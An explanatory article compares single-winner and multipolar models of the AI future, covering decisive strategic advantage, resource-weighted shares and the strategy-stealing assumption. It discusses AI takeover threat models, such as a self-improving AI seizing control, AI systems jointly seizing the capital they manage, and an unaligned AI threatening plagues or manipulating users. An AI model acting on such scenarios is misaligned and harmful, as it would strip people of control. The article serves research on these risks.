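# One dominant AI or many: how models of the AI future change when agents share resources

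## Models with one dominant AI and models with many

Researchers who study the long-term effects of artificial intelligence (AI) use two broad kinds of model. In the first, a single AI system, or a single group in control of one, becomes so powerful that its goals determine what happens from then on. In the second, many people, companies, states and AI systems share power, and the future depends on how much each of them holds and how they deal with one another. The first kind has received more attention. Researchers who extend it to many agents usually apply its account of what a powerful agent does to each agent separately, and weight each agent by its share of the world's resources. Resources are whatever lets an agent affect the future, such as computing power, energy, capital, territory or weapons.

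An agent is a person, organisation or AI system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. An AI system's principals are the people or organisations on whose behalf it acts, and the system is aligned when it pursues what they want. Alignment therefore depends on who the principals are. This hardly matters in a world with one AI and one set of principals, but with several sets of principals, an AI that faithfully serves one company may work against that company's rivals or the public.

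The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls the extreme case of concentrated power a singleton, meaning a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human) that enforced a few background rules and otherwise stayed almost undetectable. Bostrom also includes a world in which all advanced cultures have come to accept fundamentally the same values, since those cultures together would act as one agency. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

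A world has a singleton if no rival could threaten the authority at the top. A singleton can still contain many agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, so the number of agents does not show whether a world has one. In a multipolar world, such as the present one, several agents hold power and none can overrule all the others.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to take control of the world, whether or not it chooses to. Whether an agent has this advantage depends on the strength of its opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry notes that a technology sufficient for world domination in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today, and that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it.

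### The single-agent model

In the single-agent model, one AI system pulls ahead of its competitors until it has a decisive strategic advantage. The system, or whoever controls it, uses that advantage to stop others from catching up, and so forms a singleton. After that, no one can block the singleton's plans, and its goals determine the future. If each of these steps happens, the most important question about advanced AI is what the winning system's goals will be, and the most important task is to get them right beforehand.

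A model with one dominant AI is convenient because, after the takeover, nobody can outbid the agent, refuse it a trade or go to war with it. The modeller therefore needs no theory of markets, bargaining or deterrence, and doesn't have to measure anyone's holdings. In *Paths to singleton*, an essay that sorts scenarios by how many agents keep power, Hoffman argues that an established singleton would have both the motive and the means to suppress rivals. A multipolar world could then turn into a singleton but not the reverse, which simplifies the model further because only the fastest route to a singleton matters. Bostrom is more careful, writing only that a singleton might be perpetually stable, and ties this to advances in surveillance, mind control and other security technologies.

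### Where the model came from

In a 2006 journal note, Bostrom wrote up informal remarks he had published in 2002. The note is broader than the chain above, because it treats a decisive lead in AI as only one of several routes to a singleton. Others are a long historical trend from bands to chiefdoms to nation states, and a political reaction to some catastrophe. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that Earth-originating life would eventually form a singleton. He saw its main attraction as the ability to solve global coordination problems, such as arms races and a wasteful scramble for space. He saw the main danger as relying on a single system, since a bad singleton would have no better neighbours to which it could lose people and territory, as a bad state can.

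The fullest early debate over whether AI in particular would produce a single winner took place in late 2008, between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on their blogs. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and emerges only when its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. He then asked why anyone should believe such a plan, and compared it with a real case. Douglas Engelbart understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed the public its first computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But the team did not take over anything, and it dispersed after Engelbart lost most of his funding in the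 early 1970s. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users, and that a few deep ideas held by one team are no substitute.

Yudkowsky emphasized feedback, meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's tools had not. He also distinguished three possible shapes of technological progress. If progress is smooth enough, no developer wins outright, even when developers keep their discoveries secret. If it is somewhat steep, a secretive leader can build on its own advances until it dominates, but developers can prevent this by sharing technology. If it contains cliffs, as Yudkowsky believed it does for AI, a single further discovery may put one developer in a position where it can take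 over, however much everyone shared until then.

Hanson's restatement of Yudkowsky's position is almost exactly the single-agent chain. In it, an AI redesigns its own architecture and goes from much less to much more intelligent than humans in under a week. People cannot contain it, and it takes over if it wants to and then achieves whatever ends it has. The only reasonable strategy is therefore to be first with an AI whose goals are known and well chosen. Yudkowsky called this "Friendly AI", and much of what researchers now call alignment descends from it. Hanson did not dispute the strategy, given the premises, but he could not accept the speed. The rest of the chain depends on a growth rate so far above all earlier ones that rival teams have no time to react.

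That is still the central question, and neither man had data that could settle it. Hanson's historical evidence does show that how much the winner gains varies. The present form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other on Earth, whereas many competitors survived the rise of farming and industry. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily between competitors than it used to, partly because they share standards.

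The two also disagreed about which future would be better, a separate question from which is more likely. Yudkowsky found a world without a singleton abhorrent, because agents able to attack one another would pour resources into defence and race to seize the rest of the universe. Hanson worried that any project announcing a plan for its AI to take over the world in effect declares total war on everyone else, and may provoke serious conflict even if the plan could never work. The later *Polarity Problem* draft suggests that outcomes with several superintelligences are likely to be safer because they are less likely to disempower humans.

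Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the best-known version of the single-agent model. He compared humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas, except that humans get to make the first move. Oxford University Press's summary of the book says that what happens to humanity would depend on the superintelligence's goals. The book discusses multipolar outcomes only briefly. *Superintelligence 17*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, cautions that this brief coverage probably does not reflect any broader consensus that a singleton is more likely or more important.

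Members of the same reading group questioned whether pulling ahead would give a team a decisive advantage. Under Katja Grace's 2014 post *Superintelligence 7*, they discussed the claim that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano said that even then the team would produce only a modest fraction of total output, and that after a 1,000-fold rise it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant objected that a project could match a well-chosen part of the world economy, such as the armies, rather than half of it, or could steal. Christiano answered that AI looked better suited to production than to war, so a firm that came to dominate the economy would be more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with seizing other people's.

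Cortés and Pizarro, the participants' historical example, each overthrew an empire of millions with a few hundred men, but they were also helped by diseases to which their opponents had no immunity and by large numbers of local allies. One commenter replied that an AI could find allies in the same way, by advising one human faction against another. If so, counting only what an agent owns at the start may badly understate the resources it can use.

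### What many agents add

A model with many agents needs information that a model with a single winner can leave out. According to the summary of Bostrom's chapter in *Superintelligence 17*, the extra information is about how agents interact. In practice, the modeller also has to specify how resources are divided among the agents and how their holdings change.

Suppose three agents with different goals hold 60, 30 and 10 percent of all resources. If each uses its share for its own goals and leaves the others alone, the future will reflect their goals in roughly those proportions. If the largest can conquer the other two with few losses, it gets everything. If the three fight a long war, all of them may end up with less than the smallest could have had in peace. The starting shares are the same in all three cases, so the outcomes differ only because of what the agents do to one another.

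Hoffman's essay shows how many outcomes are possible when each agent can put its resources into improving itself, trading, attacking or defending. An agent attacks when the resources it expects to gain are worth more than what it gives up by fighting. Attacking may be less worthwhile if the victim is a valuable trading partner, if other agents would band together to punish aggressors, or if the victim has arranged for its hardware to become useless on capture. Two agents may also settle without a fight. In Hoffman's example, the weaker agent holds 30 percent of their combined resources and surrenders on condition that the stronger one rewrites its own goals to spend between zero and 30 percent of the total on what the weaker one wanted.

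Foresight adds another complication, because an agent that thinks a singleton is possible may sacrifice ordinary growth to become the singleton or to stop another agent from becoming one, and its rivals will anticipate this. Separate models address the large question of whether such a contest tends to leave only one agent.

Holdings also change without any conflict. Bostrom considers a world with strong property rights, little regulation and cheap machine substitutes for human workers. Wages there fall to about the price of the substitute, perhaps below what a human needs to live on. All income goes to the owners of capital, who become very rich, while people who own only their labour depend on charity or redistribution. If every new person or AI draws on a common pool, the kinds that reproduce most come to dominate, but this effect disappears if parents must provide for their offspring from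 their own resources. Christiano suggested that the *value* of a resource might also jump. If the capacity to do AI research went abruptly from a small part of the economy to nearly all of it, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent without acquiring anything new. He did not think this very likely, since it requires that almost nobody see the change coming.

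### AI as services

In both models, advanced AI consists of one or more agents. K. Eric Drexler questioned this assumption in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He pictured advanced AI as a large collection of services that translate, design, predict or criticise, each doing a bounded task on request. Some services develop new ones, so AI technology can improve itself quickly without any single system rewriting its own code. Together, the services could do whatever a general superintelligence could, without a single mind in charge.

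Advocates of the single-agent view often reply that a system of rational parts will behave like one rational agent. Drexler thinks the case for this is extraordinarily weak. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it maximised the expected value of a numerical score, its utility function. But a translation program can trivially meet these conditions without having any preferences about the wider world. There is also no standard way to add up the utility functions of several agents into one. And a client who distrusts one service can consult its competitor, which would be impossible if the two were a single entity.

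Drexler's picture implies that if an AI service has no long-term goals of its own, a model built on shares of resources should count the computers it runs on as the resources of whoever directs it. Hoffman's framework makes a similar assumption, since it treats any intelligence without meaningful goals as either irrelevant or a resource for some agent to control. The powerful agents of an AI-rich world might then mostly be people, firms and governments, and Drexler says that his approach shifts attention from what AI systems might choose to do to what humans might choose to do with them. He does not claim that the shift is guaranteed. Developers could combine services into a unified agent, and competitive pressures could produce agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. A modeller therefore has to find out whether each AI has goals of its own or only adds to someone else's resources.

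Once that is done, extending the model from one agent to many still raises three questions. How much should each agent count, and is its share of resources the right weight? Will each agent still hold a similar share when the important decisions are made? And if the shares last, do they determine the outcome, or can bargaining, threats and conflict produce a future that reflects them poorly?

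## Weighting agents by the resources they hold

A simple way to decide how much each agent counts is to divide its resources by the total. If agent i holds resources rᵢ, its resource-weighted share is

wᵢ = rᵢ / Σⱼ rⱼ

The sum runs over all agents, so the shares add up to 1. The modeller then groups agents into value blocs, each consisting of all agents that would put resources to the same final use. A bloc's share is the sum of its members' shares. If three companies hold 15, 10 and 5 percent of the world's resources and would all eventually use them for the same purpose, they form one bloc with 30 percent, however hard they compete in the meantime.

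One agent can also belong to several blocs. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from the research group Forethought, notes that individuals may divide their resources among selfish uses, moral uses, and uses they wrongly believe to be moral. If an agent holds 10 percent of all resources and would spend half on itself and half on preserving nature, it adds 5 percentage points to each of two blocs.

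A group's share of the population can differ greatly from its share of resources. Suppose 900 agents hold 1 unit of resources each, and 10 agents hold 210 units each. The 900 agents make up 98.9 percent of the population but hold only 30 percent of the resources (900 of 3,000 units). If each agent uses its resources for its own ends, a forecast based on headcount will overstate the larger group's influence more than threefold.

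Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, shows how a headcount can mislead. Fortune (2026) reported that the site claimed more than 1.6 million registered agents, while researchers at the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in its database, or about 94 agents per owner. Nobody could verify whether a given post came from an agent or from a person posing as one.

This problem is worse among AI agents than among humans, because software can copy itself. If an agent splits its holdings among 1,000 copies with the same goals, the number of agents with those goals rises a thousandfold, but their combined share of resources stays the same. That share rises only if the copies earn or seize more resources.

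### From a probability to a share

In the single-agent model, the important number is the probability p that the winning AI has good values, meaning whatever values the modeller hopes the future will reflect. To apply an argument from this model to a world of many agents, the modeller reinterprets p as the share of all resources held by agents with good values.

In *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf doesn't always require good priors*, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor gives a reason for weighting agents by the resources they hold. Convergent instrumental subgoals are intermediate aims, such as making money, that help with almost any final goal. People whose AI systems pursue these aims well on their behalf gain power. Unless some disaster prevents everyone from colonising space, Taylor expects the fraction of the reachable universe that humans end up with to be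 close to the fraction of power they hold when colonisation begins. If so, what fills the universe depends mainly on whether anyone can colonise it and on the long-run balance of power between humans and AIs. Taylor has also proved some theorems about whether a share of power held today lasts until colonisation begins.

In an article on existential risk, Forethought uses a similar picture to argue against the idea that the future will almost certainly be either extremely good or nearly worthless. That idea is natural if one agent takes everything. But if several groups divide space roughly in proportion to their power at the time of settlement, the future could achieve anything from 0 to 100 percent of its possible value, depending on how much territory goes to the groups that use it best. The future would then be slightly better if groups with better values got slightly more territory, which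 isn't true when a single winner's values have already decided everything.

Let V(x) be the value of a future in which agents with good values control a fraction x of all resources, with V(0) = 0 and V(1) = 1. In the single-agent model, the good AI gets everything with probability p and nothing otherwise, so the expected value is p × V(1) + (1 − p) × V(0) = p. In the divided world, good agents hold a share p of the resources, so the value is V(p). The probability and the share are equivalent for every p only if V(x) = x, which means that values are linear and twice the resources yield twice the good. The table gives the results for p = 0.3.

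| How value depends on the share x | One AI, 30% chance of good values | Divided world, 30% share |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: V = x | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Diminishing returns: V = √x | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Increasing returns: V = x² | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Linear, but any hostile holder of 10% can ruin everything | 0.30 | 0 |

With diminishing returns, the first 30 percent of resources achieves more than half of what is possible, so a guaranteed 30 percent is much better than a 30 percent chance of everything. With increasing returns, the gamble is better. The last row assumes that at least one hostile agent holds a tenth of all resources, which is easily possible when agents without good values hold 70 percent. The single-agent gamble is still worth 0.30, because a good AI that wins has no hostile neighbours.

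With linear values, the gamble and the divided world have the same expected value, but the gamble ends in either 0 or 1, while the divided world yields 0.30 for certain. Someone who cares about avoiding the worst outcome may therefore prefer the divided world.

### When the translation fails

The translation works only if resources are divisible, values are linear, and agents neither interfere nor trade with one another.

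Agents can divide territory in space, but some decisions have only one outcome for everyone, such as whether humanity launches an early race to settle other galaxies or holds back. If a lottery weighted by resources settled the matter, a bloc's share would become a probability again, and a bloc with 30 percent of resources would have a 30 percent chance of getting its choice. If the largest bloc decided instead, a 30 percent share might give its holder no influence over the outcome.

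Linearity is more contentious. Many people would think that a future with a hundred billion free and happy people, almost no suffering and a restored natural world would have most of the value any future could have. If they are right, people with good values would need only a tiny share of the universe to achieve nearly all possible value, and the square root in the table is far too pessimistic. Forethought replies that this holds only if the other groups do no harm with their shares. If goodness has an upper limit but badness does not, a small region devoted to happiness could reach that limit while a large region devoted to suffering still made the total negative.

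The same article gives two reasons why linear values may be a reasonable approximation. First, a curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, so if the universe already contains a great deal of value, for example in alien civilisations, whatever one group adds counts almost linearly even when value has a limit. Second, people may spend very large fortunes differently from small ones. Once they have all the comfort they can enjoy, they may put further resources into goals without an obvious stopping point, such as doing good, building temples or collecting galaxies. This second reason concerns what holders want rather than how much good their share does, and if their goals are linear but worthless by the modeller's standards, their resources belong to another bloc.

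Interference can make the number of holders matter more than their shares. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* illustrates this with a toy model that includes "destroyers", agents who reduce the value of the future to zero if even one of them holds power. If each holder has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a destroyer, a world with one holder almost certainly has none, but a world with 10,000 independent holders has only about a 37 percent chance of having none. A modeller who thinks one small holder can do this kind of damage should therefore count agents equally, at least those with enough resources to do it. Forethought considers unilateral destruction on this scale rather unlikely, since the others could foresee the danger and demand verifiable commitments before letting anyone leave the solar system. Threats are another form of interference. Forethought's *Will morally motivated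 actors steer us towards a near-best future?* raises the concern that a group might commit itself to producing things others consider bad unless they hand over resources, and might sometimes carry out the threat.

Agents usually trade because both sides expect to gain, and trade can greatly change what each agent ends up holding. In the same toy model, most holders of power are "easygoers", who want a pleasant life in or near the Milky Way and care little about the rest of the universe. A few "bodhisattvas" want to fill as much space as possible with flourishing beings, and a few "rivals" want the same space for something incompatible. When distant galaxies are auctioned, easygoers hardly bid, so bodhisattvas and rivals divide the galaxies between them. The model equates the value of the future with B/(B + R), where B is the number of bodhisattvas and R the number of rivals.

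Suppose 1 in 10,000 holders is a bodhisattva, another 1 in 10,000 is a rival, and both have average wealth. The bodhisattvas start with about 0.01 percent of all resources but can expect to end up with half of the distant universe, because most other holders wouldn't spend their wealth on it. Their share of the resources that agents would spend on distant space is therefore a more useful figure than their share of all wealth.

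The model also shows that adding holders raises the expected value only up to a point. If p is the rate of bodhisattvas and q the rate of rivals, the expected value is p/(p + q) multiplied by the chance that at least one of either kind is present. With the rates above, this is about 9 percent for 1,000 holders, 43 percent for 10,000, and almost exactly 50 percent for 100,000. Beyond that, more holders make the result more predictable but no better on average. When Forethought adds destroyers, at a guessed rate of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million, the benefit of more holders ends at roughly 10,000. Forethought acknowledges how much these figures depend on guesses, and the exact optimum deserves little weight.

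Agents can also compromise before any of them has won. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) argues that agents with different values who compete for power may each expect to do better from a deal than from a winner-take-all fight. This follows from the square-root case in the table, where a guaranteed 30 percent share is worth almost twice as much as a 30 percent chance of getting everything.

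### Which agents to count as one

The shares depend on how the modeller groups agents. Hoffman assumes that agents with the same utility function will coordinate well enough to count as one. On this assumption, a million copies of an AI model that all pursue the same final outcome form one bloc, even if they run in different countries for different customers.

Copies of one model do not always want the same outcome. If each copy faithfully serves its own user, the resources it handles belong to that user's bloc, and copies with different users may serve different purposes. Copies can also conflict even when their goals are worded identically. For example, two agents may each want to be the richest in the world, but each would use the world's wealth differently. Agents belong to the same bloc if they would all be content for any one of them to hold all the resources.

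Assets that an AI manages on its principals' instructions count towards the principals' share, and so do the computers that run Drexler's AI services. If the AI might divert the assets to its own ends, the modeller needs a separate calculation. Suppose AI systems manage 40 percent of the world's capital and there is a 10 percent chance that they would all seize it together. Their expected share is 4 percent, but their actual share would be either nothing or 40 percent.

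If every company uses copies of one AI model, a 30 percent chance that the model has good values means a 30 percent chance that nearly all AI systems have good values, not that 30 percent of them do. Otherwise, nearly none do. Although this world has many agents, its outcome is almost as uncertain as that of a world with one.

### The effective number of agents

The effective number of agents, 1/Σwᵢ², summarizes how concentrated resources are in a single number, where wᵢ is agent i's share of the total. Its denominator is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure market concentration. The effective number equals n when n agents hold equal shares and is lower when their shares are unequal.

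The formula also applies to uncertainty about agents' values. Suppose each agent independently has good values with probability p. The expected share of resources held by agents with good values is then p, however resources are divided. The variance of that share is p(1 − p)Σwᵢ², which becomes p(1 − p)/n for n equal agents. A world with unequal shares therefore has the same variance as a world with 1/Σwᵢ² equal agents.

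Three agents with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have squared shares that add up to 0.38, so the effective number is 2.6. If the first two have the same values, they form one bloc with a share of 0.8, the sum of squares rises to 0.68, and the effective number falls to 1.5. With p = 0.3, the standard deviation of the share with good values is about 28 percentage points for three separate agents and 38 points after the merger, compared with 46 points for a single agent. In the earlier example of 910 agents, the ten rich ones account for almost all of the sum of squares, and the effective number is about 20.

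When a small group seizes power together, that power may be more concentrated than the group's size suggests. Forethought's toy model assumes that any two holders of power differ as much as two randomly chosen living humans. The article calls this a major limitation, because people who stage a coup together are likely to know one another and come from similar backgrounds. Ten such people with equal shares could have an effective number much closer to 1 than to 10. The effective number also leaves out anything that depends on force, so a value of 1.5 does not indicate whether the bloc with 80 percent could conquer the other.

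### Where unequal weights come from

Unequal access to AI agents, like unequal money and computing power, may make some AI users count for more than others. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) studies the differences in power and opportunity that arise when people and organisations have unequal access to these agents. It compares AI agents to what the philosopher John Rawls called primary goods, such as income and wealth, which help people achieve their aims whatever those aims are. If the comparison is right, access to AI agents is itself a resource in the sense used here.

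They divide this inequality into availability, quality and quantity. Availability is whether someone can use an AI agent at all. A working agent needs an AI model, surrounding software and skilled people to set it up, and some people will refuse to use one for ethical or practical reasons. Quality covers the agent's intelligence, speed, reliability, ability to use tools such as databases, and disposition. The value of a disposition depends on the task, since an aggressive agent may do well in a negotiation but badly in customer service. Quantity is how many agents a user can run at once. A large team of agents can search millions of possible drugs in parallel, which no single agent could do in a reasonable time.

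Differences in the number of agents multiply with differences in how much work each agent does. For example, a firm with 1,000 agents that each do twice as much work as a household's single agent has roughly 2,000 times the household's capacity. The true ratio could be lower if the extra agents run out of useful work, or higher if some tasks only become possible at scale. Two users with identical agents may get different results if one has better hardware or is better at directing them.

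A modeller can account for how well each agent uses its resources by multiplying those resources by an efficiency factor before calculating shares. If two firms have equal computing power but one gets twice as much work out of each unit, their shares become two thirds and one third. But if the modeller measures resources in money and a company has paid more for better agents, applying the factor counts the same advantage twice.

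Some advantages are also hard to assign to a single owner. Sharp and colleagues note that agents depend on software, data and payment systems, and that the cloud providers, banks and platforms that control these systems can decide what other people's agents can do. A firm that runs a tenth of the world's AI agents could lose most of their usefulness if a supplier changed its terms. But falling prices and diminishing returns to quality could give most people agents good enough for ordinary purposes. The paper is a conceptual framework and does not estimate how much each of these factors matters.

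### Why power is not a single number

All of this assumes that a modeller can add different resources together. Market prices are the obvious way, but they can change suddenly, as in Christiano's scenario for AI research. Suppose one agent owns 80 percent of the world's computing power and 20 percent of its energy, and another owns the rest. If computing power makes up 90 percent of the total value of both resources, the first agent's share is 74 percent. If energy later makes up 90 percent, the same holdings give it a share of 26 percent.

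Taylor gives an example in which no single number could correctly measure a person's power, even at today's prices. Suppose the sun will turn either green or blue in ten years, and people disagree irreconcilably about which. Each person buys solar panels that absorb the colour they expect. A person's power then depends on which colour the sun turns, so the modeller needs at least two numbers for each person, one for each possible future.

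If an AI system is buying panels for a user who has no opinion about what colour the sun will be, Taylor's remedy is to buy the two kinds in the same proportions as everyone else. If 60 percent of all panels absorb green, the AI spends 60 percent of the user's budget on green panels and the rest on blue ones. With a budget of 10 units in a market where others own 54 green units and 36 blue ones, the user gets 6 of 60 green units and 4 of 40 blue units, and produces 10 percent of the energy whichever colour appears. If the AI bought only green panels, the user would produce about 16 percent of the energy under a green sun and none under a blue one. The remedy works like an index fund, which matches the market without predicting it by holding every company in proportion to its size.

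Taylor accepts that the user would do better with well-founded beliefs about the sun, but the user does not fall behind anyone by lacking them. She applies the same reasoning to disagreements about when and where resources matter. An agent that cares mostly about the distant future will buy different things from one that cares about the next decade, and agents may disagree about which parts of the universe are best to colonise. In each case, an AI can preserve its user's relative position by acquiring the same kinds of power, in the same proportions, as the agents the user wants to keep up with.

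Some people may prefer to hold more resources in some possible worlds than in others. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a possible future in which people make deals to concentrate their influence in the worlds where they believe the moral stakes are highest. Suppose the sun is equally likely to be green or blue, and someone would have 10 percent of its energy in either case. They could make a deal to have 20 percent if it is green and none if it is blue. Their expected share would still be 10 percent, but if they think far more is at stake under a green sun, they would consider this much better than their original holdings.

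Taylor's remedy also has a practical use in AI alignment. An aligned AI can keep up with an unaligned one without settling every hard question about the future, as long as its designers can work out what kinds of power the unaligned AI would acquire and have their own AI acquire the same kinds. This works only if those kinds of power are visible and available to more than one agent. An AI can match a rival's mix of solar panels fairly easily, but it cannot acquire a proportional share of a secret discovery or of a weapon that only one side has.

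## Does a share of resources now secure the same share later?

Nobody in Taylor's solar panel example fights, hides anything or makes threats. Taylor also asked, more generally, how large a share of the world's power a group can secure for later if it holds most of that power today but doesn't know which resources will matter. She answered this for an idealised class of games. Christiano then used her answer to propose a looser assumption about the real world, and researchers still disagree about whether it is a good approximation.

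### Taylor's symmetric games

In what Taylor calls a unit-sum game, n players compete for a prize of fixed size, such as the reachable universe. Each player i chooses an action aᵢ and receives a share sᵢ(x, a₁, …, aₙ), which depends on every player's action and on an unknown fact x, such as the future colour of the sun. No share is negative and the shares add up to 1, so the players can affect how the prize is divided but cannot enlarge or destroy it.

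The game is symmetric if two players who swap actions also swap shares. Every player then has the same abilities and power. A modeller can represent an agent with ten times the resources of another by counting it as ten players.

A coalition is a group of players who choose their actions together. They may choose at random, for example by rolling dice that outsiders cannot see. Taylor asks what expected share (the average over these random choices) a coalition can secure, whatever x turns out to be.

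Taylor's first theorem is that for any number of players and any small number ε, there is a symmetric unit-sum game in which every coalition with more than half of the players can get an expected share of at least 1 − ε. In the game she constructs to prove this, each player picks a whole number from 1 to k, and the players who picked the most popular number split the prize equally. Suppose there are 100 players, k is 1,000, and 51 players form a coalition. They secretly draw a number at random and all choose it, so it is certain to be the most popular. Each of the other 49 players has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing it, and a correct guess earns at most 1/52 of the prize. Together, the outsiders expect less than 0.1 percent of the prize, although they make up 49 percent of the players. Minorities may do much better in real competition than in this game, but because such games exist, no strategy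 can guarantee a minority a substantial share in every symmetric unit-sum game.

Taylor's second theorem does give large majorities a guarantee. If a coalition has at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number greater than 1, and knows the strategy of everyone outside it, it can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k for every possible x.

If k = 100, a game might have 1,000 players, with 990 in the coalition and 10 outside it. The coalition divides itself into 99 groups of 10, and each group copies the outsiders' strategy. If that strategy uses dice, each group rolls its own. All 100 groups of 10 now play the same way, so by symmetry they have the same expected share of the prize. The shares add up to 1, so each group's expected share is 1/100 and the coalition's is 99/100. The coalition doesn't need to know x, because by copying the outsiders it benefits from any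 insight they have into the colour of the sun and shares any mistake they make about it.

Taylor points out that the copying strategy is fairly safe from spies. A small group can usually keep a secret more easily than a large one. In the number game, the majority's 51 players have to share a secret, so a single spy would ruin their plan. In the copying strategy, each group of 10 only has to keep secrets among its own members, just as the outsiders do.

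Copying is harder in practice than in the proof. Agents start from different places, so a good way to gain resources in one place may be useless in another. Taylor suggests treating an action as a method for turning an agent's circumstances into a plan for gaining resources, but she leaves open how an agent could work out a rival's method well enough to copy it.

One reader wondered whether the second theorem just means that a majority can always avoid losing a fair game. Taylor agreed that she had shown only that a majority can get a share proportional to its size. Another reader described a five-player game in which some majorities cannot get even that. Each player picks red or blue. Those who pick the more common colour each pay a dollar, and the others split the money. If two players team up and pick one colour each, the other three are certain to lose. If all three pick blue, they pay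 3 dollars and get nothing back. If two pick blue and one picks red, they pay 2 dollars and get back 1.50. This is the best they can do, and under the reader's conversion of payoffs into shares of a fixed prize, it gives them exactly 50 percent, although they are 60 percent of the players.

With more players and colours, a coalition of almost two thirds may be unable to get more than half of the prize. Suppose 100 out of 299 players each pick a different one of 100 colours, and only the least popular colours win. The other 199 players make up 66.6 percent of the total but can get at most half of the prize. Taylor's bound is therefore sharp, meaning that no better guarantee holds for all symmetric games. The guaranteed share rises in steps, from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. A coalition with 66 percent of the players can count on only 50 percent of the prize, whereas one with 98.9 percent can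 count on almost exactly 98.9 percent. The objection therefore matters for narrow majorities but hardly at all for overwhelming ones.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano imagines a world in which unaligned AI controls 1 percent of all resources and humans control the other 99 percent. If the humans divided into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, Taylor's argument suggests that they could expect about 99 percent of the universe's resources to go to things humans like. This depends on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future has an analogue that would give an equally large group of humans about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to do with it, which matters because humans don't yet know what they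 want in the long run.

The assumption is most plausible for money. An aligned AI can run the same kind of business as an unaligned one and put the profits into a different bank account. Strategies that depend on other people are harder to copy. If an agent gains influence by working with people who share its values, a rival can do the same only if its own values are at least as common. A majority can therefore copy a minority's strategy, but not the reverse. Obscure parliamentary rules may also allow some manoeuvres that help only one set of values.

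Christiano also gives a reason to focus on relative influence. Distant stars mostly determine what anyone can eventually achieve in space, and they change over millions of millennia, while human decisions might speed up or delay settlement by decades. He therefore thinks that, unless humanity dies out, today's decisions affect the long run mainly by changing how much weight each set of preferences has.

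The name comes from an argument about two-player games such as gomoku, in which players take turns placing stones and try to get five in a row. Suppose the second player had a guaranteed way to win. The first player could make any opening move, since an extra stone never hurts, and then use the second player's method. Both would be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such method. The argument doesn't show how the first player should play. As *Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021) notes, human players who go second at gomoku win all the time.

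Christiano similarly expects an aligned AI to find good plans by using the same methods its rival used, rather than by watching the rival and imitating each move.

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* compares humanity to a hedge fund with a million dollars that gives $100,000 to a competitor by mistake. If the fund splits its remaining $900,000 among nine smaller funds that invest as the competitor does, each should earn the same return on average, and the original fund should keep its 90 percent of the total. This could fail if the competitor hides its methods, or if the fund knows them but lacks the engineers to carry them out. Enough detail about the methods can make up for a lack of skill, since a fund with the competitor's source code and data could run the same program. The essay therefore suggests that interpretability research, which studies how AI systems work internally,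 could help humans use strategies they could not have found themselves.

### Eleven ways the assumption could fail

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail and considers AI alignment the most important. If every sufficiently capable AI wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would be an excellent strategy for someone who wanted paperclips but useless for everyone else. Alignment is therefore still necessary under the assumption, but the goal is more modest, because aligned AI would only have to be as good at gaining influence as unaligned AI.

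Values can also change over generations. A sixteenth-century noble with very specific wishes for the future had little chance of fulfilling them, because later generations wanted other things. Christiano calls this the most obvious way strategy-stealing has failed in the past. He worries about it perhaps a tenth as much as about other changes in values, partly because his own values are the result of many generations replacing one another. He also thinks there is a good chance that machines will make most decisions within 60 years, which would make handing over to the next generation optional. Institutions may have a similar effect. If large organisations work best when they pursue something easy to measure, society may end up pursuing it too, whatever its members want. Christiano thinks institutions are currently much weaker than humans in this respect.

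Humans are also physically fragile. An AI that only cares about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague or destroy ecosystems that humans rely on, and an AI that wants to keep humans alive could not make the same threat in return. The advantage might go the other way, since machines depend on complex infrastructure. But a rival may not need to kill anyone if an aligned AI's goal is to do whatever its user wants, because the rival can redirect the AI by manipulating the user. People could protect themselves by speaking to others only under tightly controlled conditions, but many would find this much harder to accept than physical isolation.

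Persuasion can favour some values over others even if only humans are competing. It may be easier to convince people to maximise the complexity of the universe than to adopt a subtler set of values. People with simple, catchy values could then gain influence through persuasion in a way that people with subtler values could not copy. Christiano thinks this matters more than human fragility because it could happen before anyone has powerful AI.

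Bargaining might favour a minority too. In Christiano's example, 99 percent of agents have one set of values and 1 percent have another, and the 1 percent threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The majority has no equivalent threat. Christiano has no firm view on how serious this problem is, which depends on the theory of threats and trade.

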